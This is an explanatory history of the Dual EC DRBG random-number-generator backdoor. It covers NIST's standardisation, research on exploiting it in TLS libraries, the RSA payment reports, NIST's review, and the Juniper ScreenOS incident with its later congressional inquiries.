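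NIST included a procedure for users who wanted to generate their own points verifiably at random, but it recommended the listed points and required them in products seeking certification under the federal standard FIPS 140-2. Every generator that uses the same P and Q has the same d, so an attacker who holds the d for the standard P-256 points can use it against every product that uses those points.

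### Additional input and the change of March 2007

The standard lets a program mix additional input, such as the time of day, into the state whenever it asks for random numbers. In the original version of June 2006, the additional input interfered with the attack even when the attacker knew it.

Let h be a hash of the additional input. At the start of a request, the generator combines s(i) with h by an operation called XOR, written ⊕, which compares two numbers bit by bit and writes 1 wherever they differ. The update becomes

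s(i+1) = x((s(i) ⊕ h)P).

The attacker can still compute s(i)P from the previous output. If the generator had added h to the state, she could have computed hP and added it to s(i)P. But the generator combines h and the state with XOR, which does not carry as addition does. In the small example, take s(1) = 9 and h = 5. Then 1001 ⊕ 0101 is 1100, or 12, whereas 9 + 5 is 14. The generator's next state is x(12P) = 13, but the attacker can only add 9P to 5P, which gives her 14P and the wrong state, 10. To correct this, she would have to know where s(i) and h both have a 1. On P-256, h usually has about 128 ones, and she would have to guess the matching bit of s(i) for each of them.

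This obstacle arose only when a program used additional input and asked for no more than 30 bytes at a time. The generator mixes in the input once per request, so a longer request produces at least two blocks with no input mixed in between them. An attacker who sees the first block can recover the state behind the second. She then knows the state as a number and, if she can guess the next request's input, can XOR the two.

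In March 2007 NIST added a line to the algorithm that updates the state once more at the end of every request, with s(i+1) = x(s(i)P), before the generator mixes in anything new. The attacker can therefore compute s(i+1) as before and mix in h herself. In the example, the generator first replaces 9 with 16 and then combines 16 with 5, and the attacker can do both. She still has to know or guess the additional input, so the attack fails in both versions if that input is unpredictable.

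NIST's list of revisions gives "backtracking resistance" as the reason for the March 2007 change. This means that a thief who steals the current state should not be able to work out earlier outputs. The 2006 version had a small weakness here, because the thief could recompute the most recent output, though none before it. The research website Dual EC DRBG describes a simpler remedy in *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007*, which is to produce the output first and update the state afterwards. That would have given full backtracking resistance and run 1.5 times as fast when a program requested one block at a time, while keeping the obstacle to exploiting the backdoor.

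The website's theory is that NIST introduced additional input without knowing about the backdoor, and that the NSA had the standard changed when it noticed the problem. The purpose of the change is unclear, according to the website. The simpler remedy is only weak evidence for the theory, because an editor correcting a finished standard might well prefer adding a line at the end to reordering the algorithm.

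### Attacks on TLS connections

Shumow and Ferguson had tested the generator by itself. To read someone's web traffic, an attacker also needs the program to reveal enough of the generator's output. *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (Checkoway, Fredrikson et al., 2014) investigated whether real software did so. TLS is the protocol that encrypts connections to websites. When a connection opens, the server sends some random values unencrypted, including 28 random bytes called the server random and usually a session ID of up to 32 bytes. It also picks a secret exponent for a Diffie-Hellman exchange. If all of these come from Dual EC, an attacker can use the public values to predict the secret exponent.

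Checkoway and colleagues didn't know d for the standard points, so they made their own backdoor. They picked a random e, computed a new point Q′ = eP and the matching d, and replaced Q with Q′ in four software libraries: the C and Java versions of RSA Security's BSAFE, Microsoft's SChannel, and OpenSSL. OpenSSL's source code is public, but they had to reverse-engineer the compiled code of the other three. In BSAFE for C, for example, they had to find and replace long tables of precomputed multiples of Q. They then recorded connections made with the altered libraries and tried to decrypt them on a cluster of 16 processors.

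They succeeded in every case, although the time varied enormously:

| Library and situation | What the attacker has to guess | Longest time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| BSAFE for C | 2 bytes, and where a block begins | 0.04 |
| BSAFE for Java | 4 bytes | 63.96 |
| SChannel, using earlier connections | 4 bytes | 62.97 |
| SChannel, using one connection | 2 bytes, and about 18 bits of the session ID | 182.64 |
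| Repaired OpenSSL, process number and counter known | 2 bytes, and the time in microseconds | 0.02 |
| Repaired OpenSSL, only the counter known | 2 bytes, the microseconds and the process number | 83.32 |

Small programming decisions account for most of these differences. BSAFE for C saved leftover random bytes for later, so the session ID and the server random together always contained a complete 30-byte block and part of the next, and the attack took about two seconds. The Java version did not generate its session IDs with Dual EC, so the attacker saw only the 28 bytes of the server random and had to guess two more, which multiplied the number of candidates by 65,536.

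SChannel generated its secret exponent before the server random. An attacker therefore had to use the server random from an earlier connection or work from the session ID, part of which SChannel overwrote. Working from the session ID took about three hours, but SChannel reused each exponent for up to two hours, so one successful attack could expose many connections.

OpenSSL contained a bug that shut the generator down as soon as anyone selected Dual EC, even though the library had passed federal certification. Probably nobody had ever used Dual EC in OpenSSL without first fixing the bug, as the researchers did. OpenSSL was also the only one of the four libraries that used additional input, which it built from the time, a counter and the process ID. The attacker could guess these values, but each unknown bit of the counter doubled the work.

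The change of March 2007 made Dual EC easier to exploit in principle, but none of the attacks on these four libraries depended on it. SChannel ignored the result of the extra step, apparently by mistake, but this made no difference because SChannel used no additional input. OpenSSL requested 32 bytes for its session ID, just over the 30-byte limit, so the attack would have worked on the 2006 version too.

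The attacker only has to listen, and she can decrypt connections recorded years earlier. If the server signs its messages with the US government's Digital Signature Algorithm or the elliptic-curve version of it, she can also predict the random number used in a signature and compute the server's long-term signing key, which lets her impersonate the server.

Bernstein and colleagues quote Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, as saying in May 2014 that he had challenged critics to generate their own points and recover the output "in real life", and that no one had done it. Checkoway and colleagues had posted their results the month before. Those results show what someone who knows d could do, but not that anyone knows d for the standard points.

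The number of exposed servers is also hard to estimate. Checkoway and colleagues collected responses from 21.8 million servers. About 2.7 million appeared to use SChannel, but Windows did not use Dual EC unless an administrator selected it. Another 720 appeared to use BSAFE for Java, where Dual EC was the default. BSAFE for C, the easiest library to attack, also used Dual EC by default, but they could not count the servers running it because it normally left no recognisable mark.

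### Extended Random

*Extended Random Values for TLS* (Rescorla and Salter, 2009) proposed a TLS option that would have removed most of the guessing by letting the two sides exchange much longer public random values. Eric Rescorla worked for the company RTFM and Margaret Salter for the NSA. They had posted the first draft under this title in April 2008. The US Department of Defense had requested and paid for the work.

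With this option, a client can ask the server for up to 65,535 additional random bytes. If the server generates them with Dual EC, the attacker sees at least one complete block and enough of the next to check her guesses. This cuts the number of candidates from about 2³¹ to 2¹⁵. The option also makes attacks feasible on the two larger curves, P-384 and P-521. Their blocks are 46 and 63 bytes long, so the usual 28 bytes leave far too much to guess.

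The stated reason for the option was that the public random values should be at least twice as long as the security level, for "cryptographic parity". Bernstein and colleagues reply that the phrase has no clear meaning and that the existing 224 random bits are enough. The values mainly need to be unique, and a server that generated 10¹⁸ of them would have a chance below 10⁻³¹ of producing the same one twice. Bernstein and colleagues know of no attack that comes close to exploiting the shorter length, so the option offered users no evident benefit.

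The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains TLS, never standardised Extended Random, but Checkoway and colleagues found code for it in BSAFE for Java, turned off by a single setting fixed in the program. When they changed the setting, the server produced the extra bytes in the same request as the server random, which made the attack much faster. In 2014 they had no evidence that RSA Security had ever shipped a version with the option on, although an earlier survey of internet traffic had found clients requesting Extended Random in about one of every 77,000 connections.

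In December 2017, David Benjamin told the IETF's TLS mailing list about a fault in old Canon printers. Green wrote in *The strange story of “Extended Random”* that the printers confirmed what he and his colleagues had suspected since 2014, that BSAFE included Extended Random. He regards this as evidence of a concerted NSA effort to put backdoors into American cryptography.

At least some of this history has a less sinister explanation. *Is Extended Random A Malicious NSA Plot?* (2015) describes Extended Random as one of five similar proposals and calls the IETF process that produced them a "kaleidoscope of stupid". Rescorla had relayed a US government request for longer random values as early as August 2006, and he and Salter published a nearly identical proposal that December, which they revived as Extended Random in 2008. Paul Hoffman later wrote or co-wrote the other three, one of which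 the IETF published in 2012 as an experimental framework. A muddled committee process could explain why so many versions appeared, but not why the Department of Defense wanted longer values. The printers are evidence that the feature reached customers, but they don't clarify the reason for the request.

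## How the Dual EC backdoor was suspected, denied and exposed

The United States proposed Dual EC to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) in 2003, three years before NIST adopted it. An ISO committee had spent years drafting a standard for random number generators that did not include Dual EC. Of the 24 countries that voted on the draft, 19 approved it, and most of the 150 or more comments asked for small corrections. The United States rejected the whole draft as too shallow and submitted a 153-page replacement. Bernstein and colleagues report that the replacement described Dual EC in full, with the same points P and Q that NIST later published. ISO followed the American proposal and included Dual EC in its 2005 standard.

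The replacement was an early version of X9.82, which a banking committee was writing under the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). Kostyuk and Landau (2022), in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG*, call starting with ANSI and ISO a clever move by the NSA. Academic cryptographers examine most of what NIST proposes, but few universities pay for ANSI membership, and ISO admits only national bodies. The banking project dated from about 1998, so the NSA may not have chosen this route to avoid scrutiny, but the route did keep academics away. In the December 2013 slides *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, Kelsey says NIST later wrote its own version partly because it was hard to get comments from academics.

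### Kelsey's question about Q

John Kelsey joined the project for NIST in 2003 and became one of the two named authors of its standard. He was not a specialist in elliptic curves. In one internal draft, he wrote "I'm really blowing smoke here" next to a passage on Dual EC's security and asked for help from somebody who understood the attacks. Don Johnson of the security company Entrust had presented Dual EC at a NIST workshop in July 2004, and on 27 October Kelsey emailed him to ask where Q came from.

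Johnson answered within half an hour that Q was "(in essence) the public key for some random private key". A public rule could also have produced Q, but the NSA had "kyboshed this idea" (blocked it), and Johnson was "not allowed to publicly discuss it".

Every point on the curve is the public key for some private key, so the first half of Johnson's answer would be true however the NSA had chosen Q and is weak evidence of a backdoor. The second half matters more, because choosing Q by a public rule would have kept everyone, including the NSA, from knowing the secret number behind it. Kelsey therefore had written notice in 2004 that the NSA had blocked the obvious safeguard, but he said ten years later that he "didn't catch why this was significant then". The emails became public only in 2014.

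### Certicom's patent application

Less than three months after that exchange, in January 2005, Dan Brown and Scott Vanstone, two cryptographers at the Canadian company Certicom, filed a provisional patent application that described the whole attack. They explained that whoever set the constants might hold a trapdoor that revealed all the generator's future output. They proposed using the trapdoor to let "trusted law enforcement agents" decrypt messages, and noted that TLS connections begin with random values sent unencrypted. They also described how to prevent the attack by deriving the points from hashes of a seed, much like the idea that Johnson could not discuss.

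The US patent office refers applications that might affect national security to defence agencies, which can recommend keeping them secret. It sent this one to the Department of Defense in March or April 2005. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that the NSA, which is part of the department, knew of the backdoor by then at the latest. The patent files they cite show that the department received the application in 2005, but the first response they attribute to the NSA dates from April 2007. Neither the department nor the NSA asked for secrecy, perhaps because they saw nothing to protect or because they preferred not to draw attention to the application.

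The patent application became public in July 2006, a month after NIST issued its standard, and went almost unnoticed until December 2013. Brown later wrote that he had tried to make the possibility of a backdoor known "at first quietly", through the patent and a remark in a March 2006 paper. He had expected the greater publicity that followed to make NIST withdraw the default points. Certicom obtained patents in several countries. The American patent covers ways to avoid the backdoor, and the European patent also covers ways to exploit it.

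Certicom apparently did not warn the X9 committee, but according to Kelsey, Niels Ferguson of Microsoft did in 2005. The NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way". It wanted devices that already used them to qualify for government certification, and thought it reasonable to let other users generate their own. Kelsey recalled that the trapdoor "didn't seem like a real threat" to the committee. By 2005, people at NIST, the NSA, Microsoft and Certicom all knew that whoever had made the points could have kept a key, but the people who would use the standard did not.

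### The bias papers and the standard of June 2006

NIST published its draft on 16 December 2005 and asked for comments by 1 February. In March Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian mathematician, sent NIST a paper showing that Dual EC's output was more biased than Johnson had acknowledged in his workshop slides. Gjøsteen thought the practical effect was modest, but he argued that such flaws were unacceptable in a generator whose slowness Johnson had justified by the "increased assurance" its mathematics provided. In May Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko of the Technical University of Eindhoven improved Gjøsteen's attack, tested it experimentally and called Dual EC insecure.

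Neither paper mentioned a backdoor. Anyone could detect the bias without the secret key. NIST could have reduced the bias by having the generator discard more bits, which would also have stopped the backdoor from working.

Both papers arrived after the deadline, but NIST was still acting on other late comments, including one from Johnson on 31 March. NIST issued the standard in June 2006 with the bias intact. The Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten writes in the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) that the NSA told NIST no fix was needed and NIST took its word. Felten suspects the NSA may have wanted to protect the backdoor. The NSA could also have had an ordinary reason, since discarding bits would have made a very slow generator even slower.

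### The certification rule

NIST responded to the 2005 warning by adding an appendix on how to generate new points. Project Bullrun's *The basic back door* (2014) quotes the standard's advice to use the listed points "to avoid using potentially weak points", which made self-generated points sound riskier. The rule denying FIPS 140-2 certification to implementations that used self-generated points was a stronger deterrent.

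Companies need that certification to sell encryption to US federal agencies, and many private customers look for it too. A company that generated its own points would have protected its customers from whoever held d, but it could not have sold that version of its product to those agencies. Kelsey said in 2013 that, as far as NIST knew, nobody had used the appendix.

The rule was probably not written to defeat the appendix, because it was already in a June 2004 draft, before anyone had added the option of alternative points, and the editors left it unchanged. The NSA's request to certify existing devices does not explain the rule either, because NIST could have met that request by generating new points from a public seed, recommending those, and still allowing the old ones.

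### The public warning and NIST's answer in 2007

Ferguson and his colleague Dan Shumow presented the attack in a short talk at the Crypto conference in August 2007. The X9 committee had known about the attack for two years. Other cryptographers now knew about it too, but they did not know that the NSA had refused a public derivation of Q.

Schneier's *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG* brought the matter to a wider audience that November. He wrote that there was no way to know who had the secret numbers, if anyone did. It could have been the NSA, an employee acting alone or someone on the standards committees. Even if nobody had them, he thought the design was fragile, because anyone who solved a single instance of the curve problem could break every copy of the generator. He advised readers not to use Dual EC "under any circumstances".

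Schneier was also puzzled. He wrote that Dual EC made no sense as a trapdoor because it was "public, and rather obvious". It was about a thousand times slower than the other three generators in the standard, so he could not see why anyone would choose it.

Documents later released under freedom of information law contain two wordings of NIST's reply to him. NIST wrote in one that it had no evidence that anyone "has, or will ever have" the secret numbers, and in the other that it had none that someone "knows the existence of" them. In both, NIST gave this as its reason for keeping the algorithm.

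This was probably sincere as a statement about evidence. But NIST knew more than Schneier's readers did. Its staff knew that the NSA had generated the points in secret, and Kelsey had the email about the blocked alternative. Schneier had already pointed out that no one, including NIST, could prove that nobody had the secret, so NIST would be expected to lack evidence whether or not the NSA had it.

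Most cryptographers outside government then stopped worrying about Dual EC because they wrongly assumed that nobody would use such a slow and suspect generator. More than 50 certified cryptographic modules eventually included it, although NIST cautions that this does not show how many products actually ran it.

### The Snowden reports and the payment to RSA

On 5 September 2013, *The New York Times*, ProPublica and *The Guardian* reported on documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the NSA. The documents described a programme called SIGINT Enabling (SIGINT means signals intelligence, the interception of communications). Two of its stated aims were to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and to influence standards for public-key technology.

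The *Times* did not at first name Dual EC, but it described a 2006 standard in which two Microsoft cryptographers had found a fatal weakness in 2007. It wrote that classified memos "appear to confirm" that the NSA had engineered the weakness. According to the newspaper, the agency had written the standard and pushed it on the international group, privately calling the effort "a challenge in finesse". Bernstein and colleagues presume that this phrase referred to the American intervention at ISO.

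In December 2013, Reuters partly answered Schneier's question of why anyone would choose such a slow generator. It reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the preferred or default generator in the company's BSAFE library. Citing the same report, Kostyuk and Landau add that RSA's business staff made the decision, rather than its technologists.

RSA said publicly that month that it had never made a contract intending to weaken its products or put backdoors in them. It did not deny receiving money, and it declined to discuss the details of its dealings with customers. It said it had chosen Dual EC in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in improving encryption, and had later relied on NIST's judgment. Matthew Green, in *The strange story of “Extended Random”*, found it unclear exactly what RSA was denying. He allows that RSA could have chosen Dual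 EC innocently because NIST had standardised it, but by RSA's own account it made the choice two years before NIST published the standard. RSA may well have trusted the NSA and known nothing of a backdoor. If so, its denial would be true, but the payment would still have put the backdoor into its customers' products.

### Withdrawal and review

NIST reopened the standard for comment on 10 September 2013, five days after the first reports, and that month strongly advised against using Dual EC. It issued a draft without the algorithm on 21 April 2014 and formally removed it in the final revision on 24 June 2015, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*.

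Meanwhile NIST's advisory committee recruited seven outsiders to examine what had gone wrong. NIST's staff told the reviewers they had kept Dual EC because the Department of Defense was already using it and they thought a backdoor unlikely. They had asked whether the algorithm had a backdoor, when they should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have one. NIST had no elliptic-curve specialist on staff at the time. Kelsey (2015), in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, conceded that NIST had had many reasons to reject or modify the algorithm. The reviewers wrote separate reports, which varied in tone. Felten called NIST's trust in the NSA "a serious mistake", while Vint Cerf of Google thought the staff had been "probably overly hard on themselves".

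The reviewers did not hear the NSA's side. Nobody from the agency attended their main meeting, and NIST could not release its correspondence with the NSA until the NSA had checked it. Felten noted that he might have to revise his assessment once the missing documents arrived.

The committee advised NIST to hire more cryptographers and to make sure it could assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. It could not tell NIST to stop asking for advice, because a 2002 law directs NIST to consult other agencies, including the NSA. NIST (2015) replied formally that February and adopted new procedures in 2016. Kostyuk and Landau single out two changes. NIST now accepts proposals for its standards only in writing, and it identifies any NSA design as the NSA's. Under these rules, Dual EC's users would have known from the start that its points came from the NSA. By 2019, NIST also had more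 than three times as many cryptographers as the four it had employed when it approved Dual EC.

### Why NIST kept its standing

NIST's international reputation recovered quickly, which Kostyuk and Landau attribute partly to the goodwill it had built up before the scandal. NIST had chosen the Advanced Encryption Standard, now used worldwide, through an open contest in which cryptographers from many countries attacked one another's designs. In 2001 it adopted the work of two Belgians. Many researchers therefore saw Dual EC as something the NSA had done to NIST. It also helped that NIST admitted its errors.

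Their other reasons have less to do with trust. No other body could organise such contests on the same scale, and a winning design will be widely used. NIST received 82 submissions from 25 countries when it called for quantum-resistant algorithms, and ML-KEM and ML-DSA came out of that process.

This is good evidence that NIST kept its position, but weaker evidence that people trust it. Kostyuk and Landau acknowledge that not all the participants considered NIST trustworthy. Daniel Bernstein, whom they describe as an outlier, suspected that NIST still had a private channel to the NSA. Researchers can take part in an open contest without deciding whether to trust NIST, because the safeguard is that other researchers try to break each design. Dual EC also had critics, but NIST was free to overrule them, and some of the information they needed was secret.

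### The defence

In the May 2014 talk where he challenged critics to recover Dual EC's output, Richard George also said that the NSA had wanted the algorithm for its own use. He had been technical director of the NSA branch that protects government communications from 2003 to 2011. He had told the standard's editors that nobody else would adopt the algorithm, because "it looks ugly, it's really slow", and that other users could choose their own parameters.

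Some of the evidence supports him. NIST's staff also remembered that the Department of Defense was using the algorithm, and the NSA did tell the X9 committee that others could generate their own points. But users who generated their own points could not get their products certified, and the NSA had no obvious reason to pay RSA to make Dual EC a default if it expected nobody else to use it. As of 2015, Bernstein and colleagues knew of no public comment from the NSA on the certification rule, the payment or the instruction to Johnson.

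Michael Wertheimer, a former director of research at the NSA, went a little further than George. In the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in early 2015, he called the agency's failure to drop its support for Dual EC "regrettable". He thought the NSA should have dropped it as soon as researchers found the possible trapdoor, and that the cost of replacing the algorithm in defence equipment did not justify continuing. He apologised for what the NSA did after the discovery but did not admit that it had built a backdoor.

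NIST defended itself on 10 September 2013 by stating that it would not deliberately weaken a cryptographic standard. The record supports this, since Felten, who harshly criticised NIST's judgment, found that its staff had believed in good faith that there was no trapdoor. But NIST had not chosen the points, so its good faith is not evidence of the NSA's.

### How strong the proof is

Nobody has published the key d, which would settle the matter because anyone could check it. The mathematics shows only that whoever made the points could have kept d, so the rest of the case depends on documents and on how the NSA behaved.

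Two of the outside reviewers heard the same briefings and reached different conclusions. Felten wrote that Dual EC "highly likely" contained a trapdoor created by the NSA. Steve Lipner of Microsoft saw "no clear signs of a deliberate attempt" by NIST or the NSA to undermine the algorithm. Lipner was judging NIST's account of its own process, wrote that he was not a cryptographer, and treated the Snowden allegations as unconfirmed. Felten gave weight to the NSA's stated aim of weakening products and standards. That aim is relevant but general, and the link to Dual EC comes from memos that the *Times* quoted only in part.

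Most of the NSA's actions, taken individually, have innocent explanations. It may have classified the origin of the points out of habit, opposed changes so that its existing equipment would still work, and paid RSA to get a commercial product compatible with that equipment. The instruction to Johnson is harder to explain innocently. If the NSA did not have the key, it would have lost little by letting an outsider say publicly that Q could be generated by an open rule, even if it later rejected the idea.

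If the NSA kept the key, that would explain all of these actions, including its opposition to removing the bias. It would also fit what the *Times* reported from the memos. A deliberate backdoor is therefore by far the most likely explanation, though it has not been proven. There is less evidence that the agency used the backdoor. Kelsey wrote in his 2015 slides that the news stories suggested the NSA had exploited it in the field, but nobody has publicly identified a connection that the agency decrypted with d.

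## The Juniper firewalls: a backdoor re-keyed by an intruder

In the clearest known attempt to exploit Dual EC in a commercial product, an intruder replaced the constant Q with his own. On 17 December 2015 Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, announced that it had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. These devices control what enters an organisation's network and run virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between, for example, a head office and its branches.

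Juniper had been shipping the altered software to its customers. One alteration let anyone take control of a firewall with a master password, the one Fox-IT found in six hours. The other let an eavesdropper decrypt VPN traffic, and Juniper warned that there was no way to detect whether anyone had done so.

Juniper did not explain how the second alteration worked, so researchers compared the firmware from before and after the patch. ImperialViolet's *Juniper* (2015) records their conversation on Twitter. Some first thought the altered number was a public key for checking signatures, but changing that would not have helped someone who was only eavesdropping. Ralf-Philipp Weinmann then posted the error message "EC PRNG KAT failure", which pointed to a random number generator based on elliptic curves. The altered number was the x-coordinate of the generator's point Q.

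Matthew Green wrote on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that there "doesn't seem to be any unauthorized code" behind the VPN problem. Besides replacing Q, the intruder made only one relevant change, to the stored answers for a self-test in which the device runs the generator on fixed inputs and checks the output. A new Q changes the output, so the self-test would have failed with the old answers.

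### A second generator that never ran

Changing Q should not have been enough to compromise the firewall's encryption. In October 2013, after NIST had warned against Dual EC, Juniper said that ScreenOS used the algorithm safely. According to Juniper, ScreenOS used its own points instead of NIST's, and used Dual EC only to supply inputs to a second generator, X9.31, which produced the numbers that the firewall used.

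The first safeguard works only if nobody knows the secret number d that links P to Juniper's Q. Juniper has never shown how it chose Q, and by 2013 it was unknowingly shipping the intruder's Q instead. The second safeguard would have stopped the attack even if somebody knew d, because the attacker needs to see raw Dual EC output.

Willem Pinckaers, an independent researcher, noticed the error that defeated the second safeguard while he was reading Weinmann's analysis, according to CIO. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reconstructed the code from the firmware. When a program asks for random numbers, this happens:

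1. The main routine sets a counter to 0 and calls a reseeding routine.
2. The reseeding routine gets 32 bytes from Dual EC and puts them in a shared area of memory. It gives X9.31 the first 8 bytes as a seed and the other 24 as a key, and leaves the counter at 32.
3. The main routine should now overwrite the shared area with X9.31 output, 8 bytes at a time, for as long as the counter is below 32. Since the counter is already at 32, the routine writes nothing.
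4. The program reads the shared area and finds the 32 bytes that Dual EC left there.

The error arose because both routines used the same counter. By default, ScreenOS called the reseeding routine every time, so X9.31 never ran. Several experienced researchers had looked at this code, knowing that it probably contained a bug, and missed it. The laboratory that tested ScreenOS for government certification also missed it, although the certificate named X9.31 as the generator.

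### The release of October 2008

The faulty counter first appeared in ScreenOS 6.2, which Juniper released in October 2008. Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues, in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, compared that release with its predecessor and found a cluster of changes that all helped an eavesdropper who knew d:

| | ScreenOS 6.1 | ScreenOS 6.2 | How the change helped |
|---|---|---|---|
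| Generator | X9.31 | Dual EC feeding X9.31 | Gave the eavesdropper something to predict |
| Reseeding | Every 10,000 calls | Every call | Meant that the faulty counter affected every output |
| Loop counter | Private to the main routine | Shared | Let raw Dual EC output through |
| Bytes per call | 20 | 32 | Produced a complete 30-byte block |
| Nonce length | 20 bytes | 32 bytes | Put the whole block on the network |
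| Nonces prepared in advance | No | Yes | Often made one recorded connection enough |

To open a VPN connection, two devices carry out a Diffie-Hellman exchange using the Internet Key Exchange (IKE) protocol. Each device normally also sends a nonce, a random number used once, without encrypting it. IKE allows nonces of 8 to 256 bytes. Most devices on the internet send 20 bytes, and Checkoway and colleagues know of no cryptographic advantage in sending more.

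The nonce's length determines how far an eavesdropper can narrow down the generator's state. A 20-byte nonce would have hidden 12 of the 32 bytes of the point's x-coordinate, leaving 2⁹⁶ possibilities. A 32-byte nonce contains a full block and two bytes of the next, which usually narrow the state to between one and three candidates.

ScreenOS 6.2 generated nonces and Diffie-Hellman exponents in advance and filled the queue of nonces first, so an eavesdropper could use a connection's nonce to recover that connection's key. The order mattered because the attack reveals only outputs generated after the one observed. ScreenOS sends its half of the Diffie-Hellman exchange before its nonce, and if it had also generated the two in that order, the eavesdropper would have needed a nonce from an earlier connection. In the simplest configuration, the generator's first four outputs became nonces, and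 the fifth and sixth became secret Diffie-Hellman exponents. The first connection used outputs 1 and 5, so an eavesdropper who saw output 1 could run the generator forward to output 5. This did not always work, since a very busy firewall could empty its queues and generate the exponent before the nonce.

### A test on a real firewall

Checkoway and colleagues did not know d for Juniper's Q or for the intruder's. They bought a Juniper firewall, generated a Q for which they did know d, and installed it in the firmware along with matching self-test answers and a corrected checksum. They then used ordinary VPN software to make three kinds of VPN connection to the firewall and recorded the traffic. They decrypted each connection using only its own packets.

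In one of the three attacks, the two ends use the older version of IKE and identify themselves with a shared password, so the eavesdropper needs that password as well as d. The researchers used a password they knew. A real attacker would have to guess it, which is often easy because people choose weak passwords. The newer version of IKE lacks this protection, but another mode of the older version stops the attack completely by encrypting the nonces.

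The test showed that the weakness was in Juniper's own code and had been there since 2008. The intruder's Q first appeared in releases of August and September 2012. Until then, anyone who knew d for Juniper's original Q could have decrypted the same connections. Juniper's first patch, in December 2015, restored the original Q but left Dual EC and the faulty counter in place. This shut out the intruder but restored access for anyone who might know the original Q's d. The following month, after the press had covered the researchers' results, Juniper promised to remove Dual EC.

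Outsiders could in principle have worked out that ScreenOS was using Dual EC. Checkoway and colleagues found a bug that prevented the first and thirty-first bytes of every nonce from being zero. In 600 truly random nonces, the chance of seeing no zero in either position is below 1%. But the bug was present before and after the intrusion, so outsiders could not have used it to detect the new Q. To anyone without a key, the outputs under the two values of Q appear to have been computationally indistinguishable.

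### Accident or design

As far as the researchers know, Juniper's own engineers made the 2008 changes. Each change could have had an ordinary purpose. Feeding one generator into another is a common precaution. In the researchers' measurements, Dual EC took about 125 times as long as X9.31, which would be a good reason to prepare nonces in advance. X9.31 needs 32 bytes for its seed and key, so a programmer who wanted both generators to share one area of memory might well have made every output, and then every nonce, 32 bytes long. If so, the changes were related, which makes it less of a coincidence that they arrived together.

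The shared counter is harder to explain. The old routine was otherwise similar but had a private counter that worked, and the researchers call the flaw "particularly perplexing". It is also unclear why Juniper wanted Dual EC at all, since X9.31 was already an approved generator and, if it had run, would have hidden all of Dual EC's output.

Green, a co-author of both papers, leans towards thinking the bug was deliberate. Muffett's *Matt Green on the NSA Juniper Backdoor revelations & strong-arming* reproduces a 2021 thread in which Green called the bug "very coincidental". He was also suspicious because Juniper's certification documents listed another generator and did not mention Dual EC. The omission may have a more mundane explanation, since NIST's rules did not allow certification of Dual EC with a vendor's own Q, and Juniper would have gained nothing by listing it.

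The firmware does not show how Juniper chose Q or why a programmer moved a variable. Juniper's version history, bug reports and internal emails might show who asked for each change, and its former engineers might remember, but Juniper has not released such records. The counter could be a deliberate leak or a bad mistake, and there is too little public evidence to say which is more likely.

### What Congress asked

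In June 2020, Senator Ron Wyden and 15 other members of Congress sent Juniper eight questions, reproduced in cyberwar.nl's *U.S. Senators and Members of Congress probe Juniper Networks* (2020). They asked who had generated Juniper's Q and how, why the nonces had grown, why the certification filing omitted Dual EC, and what Juniper's investigation had found.

Juniper Networks (2020) replied on 17 July. Its general counsel, Brian Martin, attributed the intrusion to a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" that had gained the ability to change the source code. He wrote that Juniper had relied on NIST's standards and did not put backdoors in its products. He did not address the questions about Q or the nonces. He also wrote that the intrusion was "neither caused nor aided" by Dual EC. Green told CyberScoop that this was technically true, because the hackers had not used Dual EC to break into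 Juniper, but obscured what they did once inside.

According to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, Juniper told the security researcher Andy Isaacson in 2016 that it had added Dual EC as part of a "customer requirement", and it told Congress in 2020 that it had never investigated why it did so. It would not name the customer. SecurityWeek's *Lawmakers Ask NSA About Its Role in Juniper Backdoor Discovered in 2015* adds that Juniper said nobody involved in the decision still worked there.

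Wyden had also approached the NSA. At a briefing in the summer of 2018, senior NSA officials told his staff that the agency had written a "lessons learned" report on Dual EC. His office asked for it repeatedly, but by October 2020, his spokesman told Reuters, the NSA was saying that it could not find the report. In January 2021 ten members of Congress asked for it again. They also asked whether the NSA had known of a backdoor when it submitted Dual EC to NIST, and whether it had asked Juniper to use Dual EC, different values of P and Q, or Extended Random. Rep. Stephen Lynch's office published their questions. The report's existence suggests that the NSA thought something had gone wrong, but it does not suggest that the agency admitted building a backdoor.

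### Bloomberg's account

Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) reported that the unnamed customer was the Department of Defense. Its sources were a former senior US intelligence official and three Juniper employees who had taken part in the decision or heard about it from colleagues. They said the Pentagon had made Dual EC a condition of some future contracts, and that Juniper agreed even though its engineers knew of the suspected backdoor. The department declined to discuss its relationship with Juniper.

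Bloomberg, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document, attributed the intrusion to APT 5, a hacking group that it linked to the Chinese government. By this account, the hackers stole a file of ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer in 2012. Juniper noticed the theft but took it for ordinary industrial espionage. The hackers soon returned, reached a server where Juniper prepared new releases, and changed Q there. China's foreign ministry said that it opposed all cyberattacks and objected to accusations made without conclusive evidence.

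The account fits Juniper's references to a customer and a foreign state, and two people had separately told Reuters that investigators blamed China. But the sources are anonymous and the document is not public, so outsiders cannot check the evidence for APT 5. At least one date also looks wrong, since Bloomberg says the hackers added the master password in 2014 but Checkoway and colleagues found it in a release from April 2013.

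Even if Bloomberg is right about the Pentagon, its account explains why Juniper adopted Dual EC but not why it used its own Q. A customer who wanted the federal standard would have expected NIST's Q. If the NSA wanted to eavesdrop, NIST's Q would have suited it too, because a key for that Q does not work with Juniper's. Juniper may have generated its own Q to keep the NSA out, or somebody may have supplied one with a known key. Outsiders have not been able to find out which.

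### How "nobody but us" failed

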